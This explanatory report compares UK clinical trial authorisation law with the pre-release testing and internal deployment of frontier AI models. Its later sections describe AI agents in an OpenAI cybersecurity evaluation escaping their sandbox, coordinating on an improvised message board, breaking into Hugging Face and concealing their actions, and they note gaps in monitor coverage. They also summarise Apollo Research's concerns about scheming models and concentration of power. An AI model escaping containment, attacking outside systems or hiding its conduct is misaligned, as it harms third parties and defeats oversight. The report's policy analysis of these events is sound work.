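# Clinical trial authorisation in UK law and its analogue for testing frontier AI before release

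## Background: the two permissions a medicine needs, and the stages before an AI release

A clinical trial authorisation is a regulator's permission to test a medicine on people. In the UK, nobody may lawfully start a trial of a medicine without this authorisation from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and the approval of an ethics committee. A company that wants to sell the medicine needs a separate marketing authorisation, which usually comes years later, if at all. People who want rules for artificial intelligence often hold up medicines as the example to follow. They usually have in mind the permission to sell, and want someone independent to check the product before it reaches the market. The permission to test gets much less attention, although AI companies also use their newest models, and let outsiders try them, well before they decide on a release.

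### How a medicine reaches patients

Researchers first study what a new medicine does to cells and tissues in the laboratory. They then give it to animals to learn how a living body absorbs and clears it and at what dose it becomes harmful. This work has its own rules but needs no clinical trial authorisation, because a clinical trial in the legal sense involves human participants. The MHRA's guidance *Clinical trials for medicines*, which accompanies the rules in force since 28 April 2026, defines a trial as a study in people that aims to discover a medicine's effects, identify adverse reactions or follow the substance through the body, in order to find out whether the medicine is safe or works. The definition excludes studies that only observe ordinary treatment, and it does not mention selling the medicine.

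People first receive the medicine in the first-in-human trial. This is normally part of phase 1, a small trial, often in healthy volunteers, that looks mainly at safety and at how the body handles the drug. Phase 2 tests the medicine in patients who have the disease, to see whether it seems to work and at what dose. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group of patients. Some trials combine phases. If the results are still favourable, the company submits them in an application for a marketing authorisation, and the MHRA decides whether the medicine's quality, safety and effectiveness justify putting it on sale. Most medicines that enter human trials never reach this stage, because they turn out to be harmful or ineffective, or because the company drops them for commercial reasons.

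Before a trial can start, it needs a sponsor, authorisation from the MHRA and a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee. The sponsor is the person or organisation legally responsible for starting, managing and financing the trial, typically a drug company or a university. It can hire contractors to do the work, but it cannot hand over the responsibility, under a 2006 amendment summarised in CT Toolkit's *Regulation Flowchart* (2021). The MHRA examines the medicine and the case for giving it to people. The research ethics committee is an independent panel of experts and lay people. According to the Health Research Authority's *Transforming the UK's clinical trial landscape*, it must have at least five members, including a lay member, who together can judge a trial's science, medicine and ethics. Sponsors normally send one application, which the MHRA and the committee review in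 parallel before they issue a joint decision.

### Permission to test and permission to sell

A clinical trial authorisation covers one trial, with its own plan, participants and doses, so a medicine may receive several before it gets a single marketing authorisation. The two permissions also rest on different legislation. The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004 govern the testing, and the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 govern the sale. A trial authorisation is therefore not a provisional marketing authorisation, and this distinction matters for the comparison with AI.

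Researchers need approval to run a trial even if the medicine is already on sale, although the law makes the process lighter for some trials. The Health Research Authority describes simplified consent arrangements for studies that use authorised medicines in routine healthcare, which implies that the rules cover such studies. Trials that aren't intended to lead to a sale are covered too. Good clinical practice, the international standard for running trials properly, applies in the UK whether or not a trial is meant to support a marketing application, according to LexBlog's summary of MHRA guidance. The rules therefore cover an academic who compares two old drugs out of curiosity, because they apply to experiments on people.

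The most obvious reason to regulate that act separately is that trials can harm people. The risk is least understood for the first volunteers, because researchers have studied the substance only in the laboratory and in animals. According to UKRI's *Clinical research governance*, the trial regulations exist to protect participants' "rights, safety and wellbeing". If regulators checked medicines only before sale, the check would come years too late for these volunteers. Many medicines fail before that stage and nobody applies to sell them, so people would have taken them in trials whose plans no regulator had reviewed.

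The other reason is that the MHRA relies heavily on trial results when it decides whether a medicine can be sold. If a trial compared the medicine with the wrong alternative, or had no proper means of recording side effects, a reviewer can reject the results afterwards but can't fix the trial. Prior review catches some of these flaws while the sponsor can still change the plan. It also creates a record of the trial. Since April 2026 sponsors have been legally required to register trials publicly and to publish a summary of the results within twelve months of the end, with deferrals in some cases, so a disappointing trial is harder to hide.

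A sponsor has its own reasons to protect volunteers, because a death in a trial is a disaster for the company as well as for the family. But the sponsor also has money and reputation at stake in the medicine, and the law does not leave it to weigh those interests against the volunteers' safety by itself.

### How a frontier model reaches the public

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. The developer first trains it to learn patterns from an enormous body of text and other data, then trains it further to behave as a useful assistant. During training, the developer saves copies, called snapshots, and can test each one. Some versions have no safeguards. Developers call these "helpful-only" models because they are built to go along with any request, and testers can use them to find out what a model can do without safeguards.

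Internal deployment begins when people inside the company start using the model for real work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that develops it, and distinguish it from development, when the tool exists but is not yet used in operations. The model may write the company's software, read its confidential data or launch the training of other models, often with fewer safeguards than customers would get. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a chapter on European law, treats internal deployment as an alternative to releasing a model, while *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, treats it as a stage of weeks or months before the possible release of the most advanced models. Both happen, so a workable definition of internal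 deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it, whether or not the company ever releases it.

In external red-teaming, people from outside the company test a model before release. They look for dangerous abilities, such as help with a biological weapon, or try to make the safeguards fail. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. In Britain, the main public body that does this work is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

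A limited pilot gives selected outside users access to an unreleased model. They mostly use it for their own work rather than trying to break it, and the developer learns how the model behaves when others use it.

Public release means making a model available to the general public or any paying customer, or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer cannot withdraw weights once they are published, because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own machines.

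Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview gives an idea of how this works in practice. Its *System Card* (2026), the developer's published account of the model and the tests on it, reports that early signs during training suggested unusually strong abilities. Anthropic held the first usable version back from general internal use for a 24-hour review, which it had never done before. Staff got access on 24 February 2026, while the model was still being trained, and Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response to what the model did at work. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested it for risks that included cyber attacks and loss of control, and a few partners tried it in a small pilot. On 7 April, six weeks after the internal launch, Anthropic published the card and explained that it would not make the model generally available. Only a limited set of partners would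 have access, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic calls this a release, but it was still a limited pilot because only chosen organisations could use the model.

Two months later, Anthropic released a single set of weights in two configurations, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 went to the general public, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. The same underlying model was in public release and in a limited pilot on the same day, which fits the sequence even less well than the previous example. AISI, one of the outside testers, examined the model's cyber abilities and the strength of the safeguards.

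The order of the stages varies from model to model, and the stages can overlap. Staff may be using one snapshot while outside testers attack another and the developer trains a third. A company can also stop at any point, and it may have used a model extensively for its own work without ever releasing it to the public.

### The permission that AI proposals tend to leave out

Things also go wrong before AI models are released. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during the internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all of them with earlier versions, and the 24-hour review had missed the most worrying behaviour. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes a case in which a test, rather than the sale or release of a model, caused harm. During an internal evaluation, AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment, reached the internet,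 hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done.

A developer could fairly argue that internal use is how a company finds such problems. Anthropic judged the risk from its early versions manageable in the end, and it based its decision to restrict Mythos Preview on the results of its own testing. But a clinical trial is also how a sponsor finds out what is wrong with a medicine, and the sponsor still needs legal permission to run one.

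AI rules mostly apply once a product enters the market. Kwon and Casper trace this to habits inherited from product regulation, and contrast it with American drug law, under which companies submit trial plans and results to the regulator before and during testing. Recent laws in California and New York do address internal use, but they require companies to report on it in quarterly summaries, not to get consent before they begin. Whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment at all remains an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, comes closer to the logic of a trial authorisation. It argues that developers should at a minimum test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, but it leaves the decision to proceed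 with them.

The British debate also tends to focus on the point of sale. In December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called on developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before commercial release, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Her proposal resembles a marketing authorisation in its timing. A rule that applied only at general release would not have covered Mythos Preview in spring 2026, during six weeks of work inside Anthropic and the partner access that followed.

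As of December 2026, UK law does not require permission to test AI or to release it, and has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, as the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

Two differences complicate the case for borrowing trial authorisation from medicine. A clinical trial begins when an identifiable person who has agreed to take part receives a known substance. It is much harder to say when a frontier model is first "given" to anyone, and the developer may still be changing it while staff are using it. The people at risk also differ. A volunteer in a phase 1 trial bears most of the danger personally, whereas an employee who sets an AI agent to work may be safe while the damage falls on a company that does not know about the experiment. This could make the trial system a poor fit for AI, or it could equally justify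 stricter control, because that company never agreed to take part.

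## What UK law forbids until a trial is approved

Regulation 12 of the Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004 forbids anyone to start a clinical trial, cause one to start, or conduct one until an ethics committee has given a favourable opinion and the licensing authority has authorised the trial. The licensing authority is formally a group of ministers, but the MHRA acts for them. The ban applies to individuals as well as drug companies. A hospital doctor who gives the first dose without approval breaks the rule, and so does anyone who caused the doctor to begin. Conducting a trial includes prescribing the medicine, carrying out nursing procedures and running the laboratory tests, so the ban also covers people who join later.

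Nobody may recruit participants, or advertise for them, until the ethics committee has given a favourable opinion. Neither step requires the MHRA's authorisation, although this rarely matters now that sponsors normally get both decisions together. According to the MHRA's *Description of the Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004*, regulation 13 forbids anyone to sell or supply a trial medicine to the people running the trial until the MHRA has authorised the trial, with some exemptions for products that already have a UK marketing authorisation.

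A sponsor can do most of the preparation for a trial without permission, including writing the trial plan, finding hospitals and training staff. This is because the regulations exclude necessary preparations from the meaning of "conducting" a trial. Making the trial medicine, however, requires a separate manufacturing authorisation.

### What counts as a trial

Under the 2004 Regulations, an investigation in people counts as a trial, and so falls under the ban, only if its purpose is to find out whether a medicine is safe or works. The definition sets no minimum size or level of risk, so giving one tablet to one volunteer for that purpose is enough. Someone who receives nothing and serves as a comparison can also be a participant. But a doctor who prescribes a risky drug purely to help a patient is not running a trial.

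The exclusion for studies that only observe ordinary treatment is narrow. To qualify as what the regulations call a non-interventional trial, a study has to meet all of these conditions:

- The medicine has a marketing authorisation, and doctors prescribe it in the usual way under that authorisation.
- Current practice, and not a study plan, determines which treatment each patient gets.
- The decision to prescribe is clearly separate from the decision to include the patient in the study.
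- Patients undergo no tests or monitoring beyond what their treatment ordinarily involves.
- The researchers analyse the data with epidemiological methods, meaning that they look for patterns across a population.

A study does not count as observational if researchers allocate patients to treatments at random or add even one extra blood test. A study of a medicine without a marketing authorisation can never count, so a company cannot give people a new drug and call the study observational. Research on surgery or psychotherapy falls outside the definition of a clinical trial unless it also investigates a medicine, and separate legislation covers medical devices.

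The purpose test would be awkward to copy for AI. A company has few reasons to give people an unlicensed drug except to study it, and the law on selling medicines blocks most other uses. An AI developer has another reason to use an unreleased model, because the model is useful in its own work. If its staff used the model to write software, a definition borrowed from medicine might not cover this, though it would cover the same work if the company called it a test of the model's safety.

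Developers may need several official permissions before they ask to test a treatment, such as a gene therapy, on people. In Great Britain, researchers need licences under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 for experiments that may cause pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm to living vertebrates, or to cephalopods such as octopuses. The establishment, the project and each person who carries out the procedures need separate licences. The Home Office weighs the likely harm to the animals against the expected benefits before it licenses a project. Under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, a laboratory must assess the risks and notify the Health and Safety Executive before it first uses its premises for work with genetically modified organisms. Work in the two highest of the four risk classes cannot begin without consent.

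### One application, from submission to decision

The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025 set out the current procedure. They replaced much of the 2004 text with effect from 28 April 2026, and wrote into law the combined review that the MHRA and the ethics committees were already running. Suppose a small company wants to give a new painkiller to healthy volunteers for the first time. It submits a single application through an online portal, with a fee, the trial plan, the existing data on the drug and the information for volunteers. One ethics committee handles the application, even if the trial will run at ten hospitals.

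The authorities have seven days to confirm that the application is complete. The Health Research Authority, which runs the ethics service in England, aims to do this within one working day, according to its guide *The approvals process for applications*. If documents are missing, the company has to supply them within the seven days or submit again.

The MHRA and the committee then have thirty days to make a first decision. The MHRA must consider the safety of the trial and the protection of its participants. The committee discusses the application at a full meeting and weighs, among other things, the expected benefits against the risks. Under the amending regulations, the MHRA may also consider a sponsor's uncorrected failure to register an earlier trial or publish its results. Both bodies can consult outside experts, such as the Commission on Human Medicines, which advises the government.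 If the company chooses a later ethics meeting than the next available one, the thirty days start a week before that later meeting.

At the end of this period the authorities can approve the trial, approve it with conditions, or refuse it with reasons. A conditional approval is valid only if the sponsor meets the conditions, usually before the trial starts. According to the MHRA's guidance *Clinical trials for medicines*, sponsors keep records of how they met the conditions but do not normally have to report back before starting. The MHRA checks compliance when it inspects. The authorities sometimes give the sponsor until a set point during the trial to meet a condition. If the sponsor misses that deadline, the approval is no longer valid and the trial must stop.

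When the authorities first refuse an application, they also request further information. The company has sixty days to answer the questions or amend the application, and the authorities then have ten days to decide. If they refuse again, the application fails and the company cannot amend it further.

| Step | Ordinary time limit | If the authorities consult outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the application is complete | 7 days | 7 days |
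| First decision | 30 days | 120 days |
| Sponsor's response to a request for further information | 60 days, unless extended | 60 days, unless extended |
| Final decision | 10 days | 40 days, or 70 for advanced therapies such as gene therapy |

The ordinary limits add up to 107 days, the maximum the Health Research Authority gives for the whole process in *The way we measure and report on Combined Review is changing*. More than half of that time is allotted to the sponsor. Expert advice at both stages would raise the total to 227 days, or 257 for an advanced therapy. Treatments that use living animal cells have no statutory time limit. The law forbids the authorities from approving any gene therapy trial that would alter a participant's inheritable genes.

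A sponsor has 28 days to challenge a refusal or a condition of approval. It can make written or oral representations to an expert committee about the MHRA's decision, and can appeal against the ethics opinion to the authority that oversees the ethics committees. If it appeals, a different ethics committee has 30 days to confirm the opinion or give a favourable one, and the sponsor cannot appeal again by the same route. Some trials need further approval, for example from a specialist committee if they use radioactive substances.

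The authorities need only take "all reasonable steps" to meet their deadlines, and a sponsor that hears nothing still may not start. According to the MHRA's description of the 2004 rules, it used to have thirty days to object to a trial of an ordinary medicine, and if it stayed silent the law treated the trial as authorised. Gene therapies and some other products always needed written authorisation, and no trial could start without an ethics opinion. The amended text requires a written notice for every trial, so an overstretched regulator that misses a deadline can now hold up a trial that the old rule could have let through. Silence still counts as agreement on at least one small point, a request to vary the labels in certain low-risk hospital trials.

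### A shorter route that first-in-human trials cannot use

The painkiller company has to go through the full process, but many trials do not give anyone a new substance. Since October 2023 the MHRA has run a notification scheme for lower-risk trials, and the 2025 amendments give it a legal basis. The MHRA's announcement of the scheme, *New streamlined notification scheme for lowest-risk clinical trials*, raised the possibility of extending it to some medium-risk trials.

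Under the amending regulations, a trial is "notifiable" if the sponsor has made reasonable enquiries, knows of no significant safety concern about the medicines, and can show one of the following:

- Every medicine under test has a UK marketing authorisation, and the trial uses it as authorised or in line with established clinical practice.
- The UK approved a trial of the same medicine within the previous two years, for the same condition, by the same route and from the same manufacturing process, with a dose, frequency and duration at least as high as those now planned.
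- A regulator in the European Union, the wider European Economic Area or the United States has assessed and approved the trial.

A trial that passes one of these tests still cannot use the route if any participant is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or if it tests an advanced therapy or a medicine that people have never taken before.

The sponsor decides whether its trial qualifies and must document its reasons. The MHRA checks the claim against the criteria and, if it agrees, confirms automatic authorisation within fourteen days of accepting the application as valid. It can still insist on a full review, for example if it knows of a concern about the medicine. The ethics committee reviews the trial as usual, and *Clinical trials for medicines* says that the trial cannot start before the combined decision, which may take the full thirty days. The sponsor submits the same documents as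 any other sponsor. The scheme therefore saves the MHRA much work, but the sponsor might not be able to start any sooner.

Under the third test, a British authorisation can rest on a foreign regulator's failure to object, even though a trial can no longer go ahead just because the MHRA has not responded. In the United States, a sponsor can generally begin a trial thirty days after it notifies the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency orders a hold. The MHRA accepts confirmation that the thirty days passed without a hold as evidence of American approval.

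The scheme gives a trial lighter review if people have already taken the medicine or another regulator has looked at the trial. Trials that give a medicine to people for the first time don't qualify, however low the sponsor thinks the risk is. A comparable AI rule could give minor updates to a well-tested model a quick check and keep full review for new models. It would need a way to tell the two apart, because a developer can change a model's abilities with further training and keep its name, whereas a drug's active substance stays the same from one trial to the next.

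### Approvals that expire, and a public record

A trial's approval lapses if the sponsor recruits no participants within 24 months. The authorities can extend this period by up to 36 months and then by up to another 24, for reasons such as the trial being in a rare disease or prepared in advance for a pandemic. Once the approval has lapsed, the sponsor must notify the authorities that the trial has ended, or the MHRA will terminate it. According to *Clinical trials for medicines*, the rule doesn't apply to trials whose sponsors applied before 28 April 2026. There is a safety argument for the expiry date, because the authorities judged the trial on what was known at the time, but the regulations don't state it.

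The duty to register trials is the first of its kind in UK law, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026). The sponsor must enter the trial in a public registry before recruiting the first participant or within 90 days of approval, whichever comes first. After the trial, the sponsor must also offer participants a plain-language summary of the results.

The registration and publication rules are weakest for the earliest trials. The authorities can defer full registration of a phase 1 trial, and publication of its results, until 30 months after it ends, if the sponsor registers minimal details on time. Sponsors of any trial can ask for deferrals to protect commercial secrets, up to a combined limit of ten years after the trial ends, and the authorities can waive the duties in exceptional cases such as national defence. A deferral doesn't affect what the MHRA and the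 ethics committee see when they decide whether the trial goes ahead.

### Inspection, notices and prosecution

Anyone who breaks regulation 12 commits a criminal offence, even if no participant is harmed. The 2004 Regulations allow a fine, prison or both, with a maximum term of two years if the case goes before a jury and three months in the lower courts. It is also an offence to give the MHRA or an ethics committee materially false or misleading information that is relevant to the medicine's safety, the trial's scientific validity or the way the sponsor runs the trial. This second offence is important because the applicant supplies nearly all the evidence.

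A person does not commit an offence if they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Once a defendant produces enough evidence to raise this defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The defence therefore gives some protection to an honest sponsor that relied on a careful check of its paperwork, but probably little to one that never asked whether its study needed approval.

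The MHRA describes prosecution as a last resort. Its inspectors first try to resolve problems with the sponsor during the inspection, and the agency can then issue an infringement notice, according to the MHRA's *Clinical Trials Regulations enforcement provisions*. This formal letter identifies the rule the recipient appears to have broken, sets out the grounds, and orders specific corrections by a deadline. The MHRA must also inform the ethics committee.

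The 2025 amendments extended the MHRA's power to issue infringement notices to cover unapproved recruitment and advertising, which were already offences, and failures to register a trial or publish its results. They also made those two failures offences, along with a sponsor's failure to report the end of a trial whose approval has lapsed.

The ban can have force despite a reluctance to prosecute, because a drug company can rarely break it alone. It needs doctors to give the medicine, usually a clinic or hospital to host the trial, and often a contractor to supply the product. Each of them risks committing an offence if the trial lacks approval, so each has a reason to check for it. A frontier AI developer, however, can deploy a model internally with its own staff on computers it already controls. If unapproved internal use were banned, fewer outsiders would be able to notice a breach or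 refuse to take part, so enforcement would probably depend more on inspection and on employees who report what they see.

### Healthy volunteers before 2004

Until 2004, UK law did not require the regulator's permission to test a medicine on healthy volunteers. The Medicines Act 1968 controlled the supply of medicines for clinical trials, and it defined a trial as giving a medicine to patients when there was evidence that it might benefit them. Studies in healthy volunteers fell outside this definition because the volunteers were not patients and had no illness for the medicine to treat.

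Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament, shows the MP Simon Hughes asking the government who oversaw phase 1 trials. The health minister John Horam confirmed that studies on healthy volunteers were outside the Act's definition and that the licensing authority did not regulate them. His colleague Gerald Malone added that neither the department nor the Medicines Control Agency, a predecessor of the MHRA, had any procedures to monitor how researchers conducted phase 1 trials. The medical profession and the drug industry regulated themselves.

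In 1969 the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, the drug companies' trade body, set up a committee to investigate experiments on companies' own staff, and it published guidelines the following year. By 1996 those guidelines required approval from an independent ethics committee. Liz Allen of the research company IQVIA recalled in a talk, included in the report of the *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022*, that phase 1 studies originally needed neither regulatory nor ethical approval because nobody regarded them as treatment.

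The change came through a European directive of 2001, which the UK put into effect in May 2004. The MHRA listed authorisation for healthy-volunteer studies first among the major changes to British practice, and wrote that these studies had previously needed only a favourable ethics opinion. No general law had required even that. According to the ministers' answers, the requirement came from industry guidelines for most trials and from health service rules for the few that took place in the NHS. The 2004 Regulations cover the trials that the old definition had excluded for lack of expected benefit. They class these as phase 1 trials, defined as those in which the sponsor and investigator know of no evidence that the medicine is likely to benefit the participants.

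The 1968 Act did not cover healthy-volunteer studies, and it also exempted some trials that doctors started on their own initiative with their own patients. Among trials run by drug companies, later tests in patients came under the regulator decades before the first tests in volunteers, some of whom worked for the company that made the drug. Employees are also usually the first people to use a new frontier model, and in the UK their employer decides when they may start.

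## Internal deployment: AI use before any release decision

For a frontier model, the nearest equivalent of the first human dose seems to be the day staff start using it in their work. Until then, the developer has seen the model only in training and tests. The model then begins to handle real software and real data while the company still knows little about how it behaves.

A model can affect real systems before it has any users, whereas a medicine does nothing until somebody takes it. Developers train recent models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Many of these tasks, and many of the tests that follow, require the model to run code, which it does in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything else. If the sandbox fails, the model can affect outside systems during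 what a drug company would call laboratory work.

Definitions of internal deployment differ on whether they cover testing before a release decision. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available for access or use exclusively within the company, which could include giving testers access. Kwon and Casper's definition requires the system to be performing tasks and generating value, which arguably excludes tests. This became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into another company's systems.

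### Who bears the risk

Staff are the closest counterpart to trial volunteers, but they are probably not the people in most danger. A model that writes software is unlikely to injure the engineer who uses it. Employees can also add to the risk, whereas a volunteer in a phase 1 trial can't raise the dose. As Kwon and Casper point out, insiders can sometimes change a model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools, so an employee could steer it towards harm, either deliberately or through a badly written prompt.

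The company's own systems face a greater risk, because an internal model often has access to them that a customer's chatbot would not get. But the company chose to run this risk and would pay for much of the damage. If the damage never spread beyond the company, the case for a special law would be weak.

Some internal uses affect outsiders directly, because the model works on their data. Elon Musk has written that his company's model Grok would read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to choose what to show each user. A model that can reach the internet, with or without permission, can reach organisations that have no connection with its developer.

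A model that helps to build its successors could also put the wider public at risk. Anthropic already uses its models this way routinely. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Code is easier to count, and Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing put Claude's share of the company's code contributions at over 90% in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Progress may not have grown as much, but people who direct and review so much code probably can't check it as closely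 as code they wrote themselves.

A flaw in a model that does this work might therefore pass into later models, including ones the public uses. Drug trials rarely carry a comparable risk, because a drug on trial does not help to design the next drug. The closest parallel in UK trial law is the ban on gene therapy trials that would alter a participant's inheritable genes.

### Apollo Research's case for controls

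Stix and colleagues made an early case for controlling internal use in April 2025. Most of them worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. They argue that a company's most advanced system exists first inside the company, where its most valuable use is to do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive. A company that automates this work can improve its models faster and so extend its lead. It may then release less, to avoid helping its competitors. Some of the most capable systems could be used only inside the company, and a rule that applied on release would never cover them.

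They describe two ways this could go badly. A company might give research work to a model that covertly pursues its own goals, which researchers call scheming, and the model could gain resources and influence over later systems before anyone noticed. Alternatively, AI research inside one company might speed up so much that the company gained, without outsiders realising, enough power to disrupt democratic institutions.

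Later events support some parts of this argument better than others. Anthropic's figures show that models now do much of the work of building models, and OpenAI has disclosed that it trains powerful research models it does not intend to release. There is less evidence that companies limit releases to stay ahead. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because of test results, and it released Fable 5 to the public two months later. The scenario about political power is still largely a forecast.

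Stix and colleagues propose measures for companies to adopt, although they say that this reflects the limited scope of their work and not a view on where government should intervene. Before staff used a model, the company would test it for scheming and put controls in place. It would set rules on who could use the model and for what, and give wider access only to people who needed it. A dedicated team would monitor internal use, under an oversight board that supervised the decisions. Selected staff and government agencies would receive a system card before internal deployment began, and companies would draw up emergency plans with governments. Under these proposals, a government would know about a model before staff used it, but would have no power to refuse permission for that use.

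Stix and colleagues also looked at how other dangerous industries handle products before sale, including new drugs, medical devices, nuclear reactors and experimental aircraft. They gave most attention to biological agents and toxins, new chemicals and pesticides, which they judged the most similar to AI because the harm can spread fast, widely and irreversibly. A drug's side effects are mostly confined to the person who took it, whereas a virus that escapes from a laboratory can infect people who had no part in the experiment.

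British law treats these two dangers differently. The contained-use rules for genetically modified organisms apply to the laboratory itself, whether or not anyone plans to sell the result. These rules may be a better starting point than the clinical trial rules for a model that could escape its sandbox.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses by itself. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do and what safeguards they would need before release, so it tested them with fewer safeguards than the models its customers use. The agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. They got round both restrictions, then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident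 and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model it had never intended to release. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents had improvised, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. The agents also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and a user's account on another service that OpenAI did not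 name. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI. Axios reported the June alert, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* covered the complaint to law enforcement.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
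| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue. |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails. It fixes some weaknesses and resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
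| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, which it detected earlier that week, and says that it has told law enforcement. It does not know who is responsible. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its own agents to the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI, having notified Hugging Face, discloses its role publicly. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, publish their own analysis. |

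Hugging Face found out who had attacked it about eight weeks after a team at OpenAI had seen the first signs. The delay was partly because the OpenAI leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board their colleagues had seen in May.

A reviewer with the power to refuse might have prevented some of the harm. OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. A reviewer who asked which monitors covered the evaluations would have found this gap. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But a reviewer would probably have accepted the sandbox, because OpenAI had tested it and the agents escaped through weaknesses that nobody knew about.

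The incident also shows how hard it would be to define what needs permission. The purpose test in UK trial law would cover a safety test like this one but could miss ordinary work by staff. Kwon and Casper's definition would include that work, but it could miss the safety test. A rule for AI would have to cover both kinds of use, or depend on what a model can do and which systems it could reach.

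The outside investigation had limits that OpenAI helped to set. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period that METR and Redwood examined as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives it as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the warnings in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded. An MHRA inspector has legal powers and does not have to negotiate the questions with the sponsor.

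In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, Axios reported. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and blamed its agent's attack on the company's lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026).

### What existing law asks about internal use

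California already had a law on frontier AI. The governor had approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the previous September. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, and its public reports on individual models are due only then. But the law also places duties on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, when they use models internally:

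- They must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight.
- They must review their assessments when they decide to release a model or to "use it extensively internally".
- Every three months they must send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of these risks.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly identical duties. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It adds a requirement that large developers register with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years. The registration identifies the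 company but not the models it runs.

Neither state requires a developer to get permission before deploying a model internally. Under similar rules, a sponsor could start a clinical trial without authorisation and report to the MHRA at the end of the quarter.

How EU law applies to internal deployment is less clear and remains untested. The EU's AI Act applies to an AI system that a company puts into service for its "own use", which appears to include internal deployment. The Act's rules on general-purpose models, however, refer only to placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper think most models in internal use are covered anyway, because an explanatory passage in the Act treats a model as on the market once its provider has built it into a system that goes into service. A company usually has to do that before its staff can use the model with the company's tools and data. The Act exempts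 systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think a company that uses AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify.

Developers that sign a code of practice detailing the Act's duties agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due only when the model goes on the market. Until then, the regulator mainly sees a high-level description of the developer's procedures, so it might know how the developer says it tests its models without knowing what the newest one can do.

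Kwon and Casper compared these three sets of rules with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, and identified three gaps: it is often unclear which internal uses the rules cover, the checks do not keep up with models that change continuously, and regulators cannot find out for themselves what companies are running.

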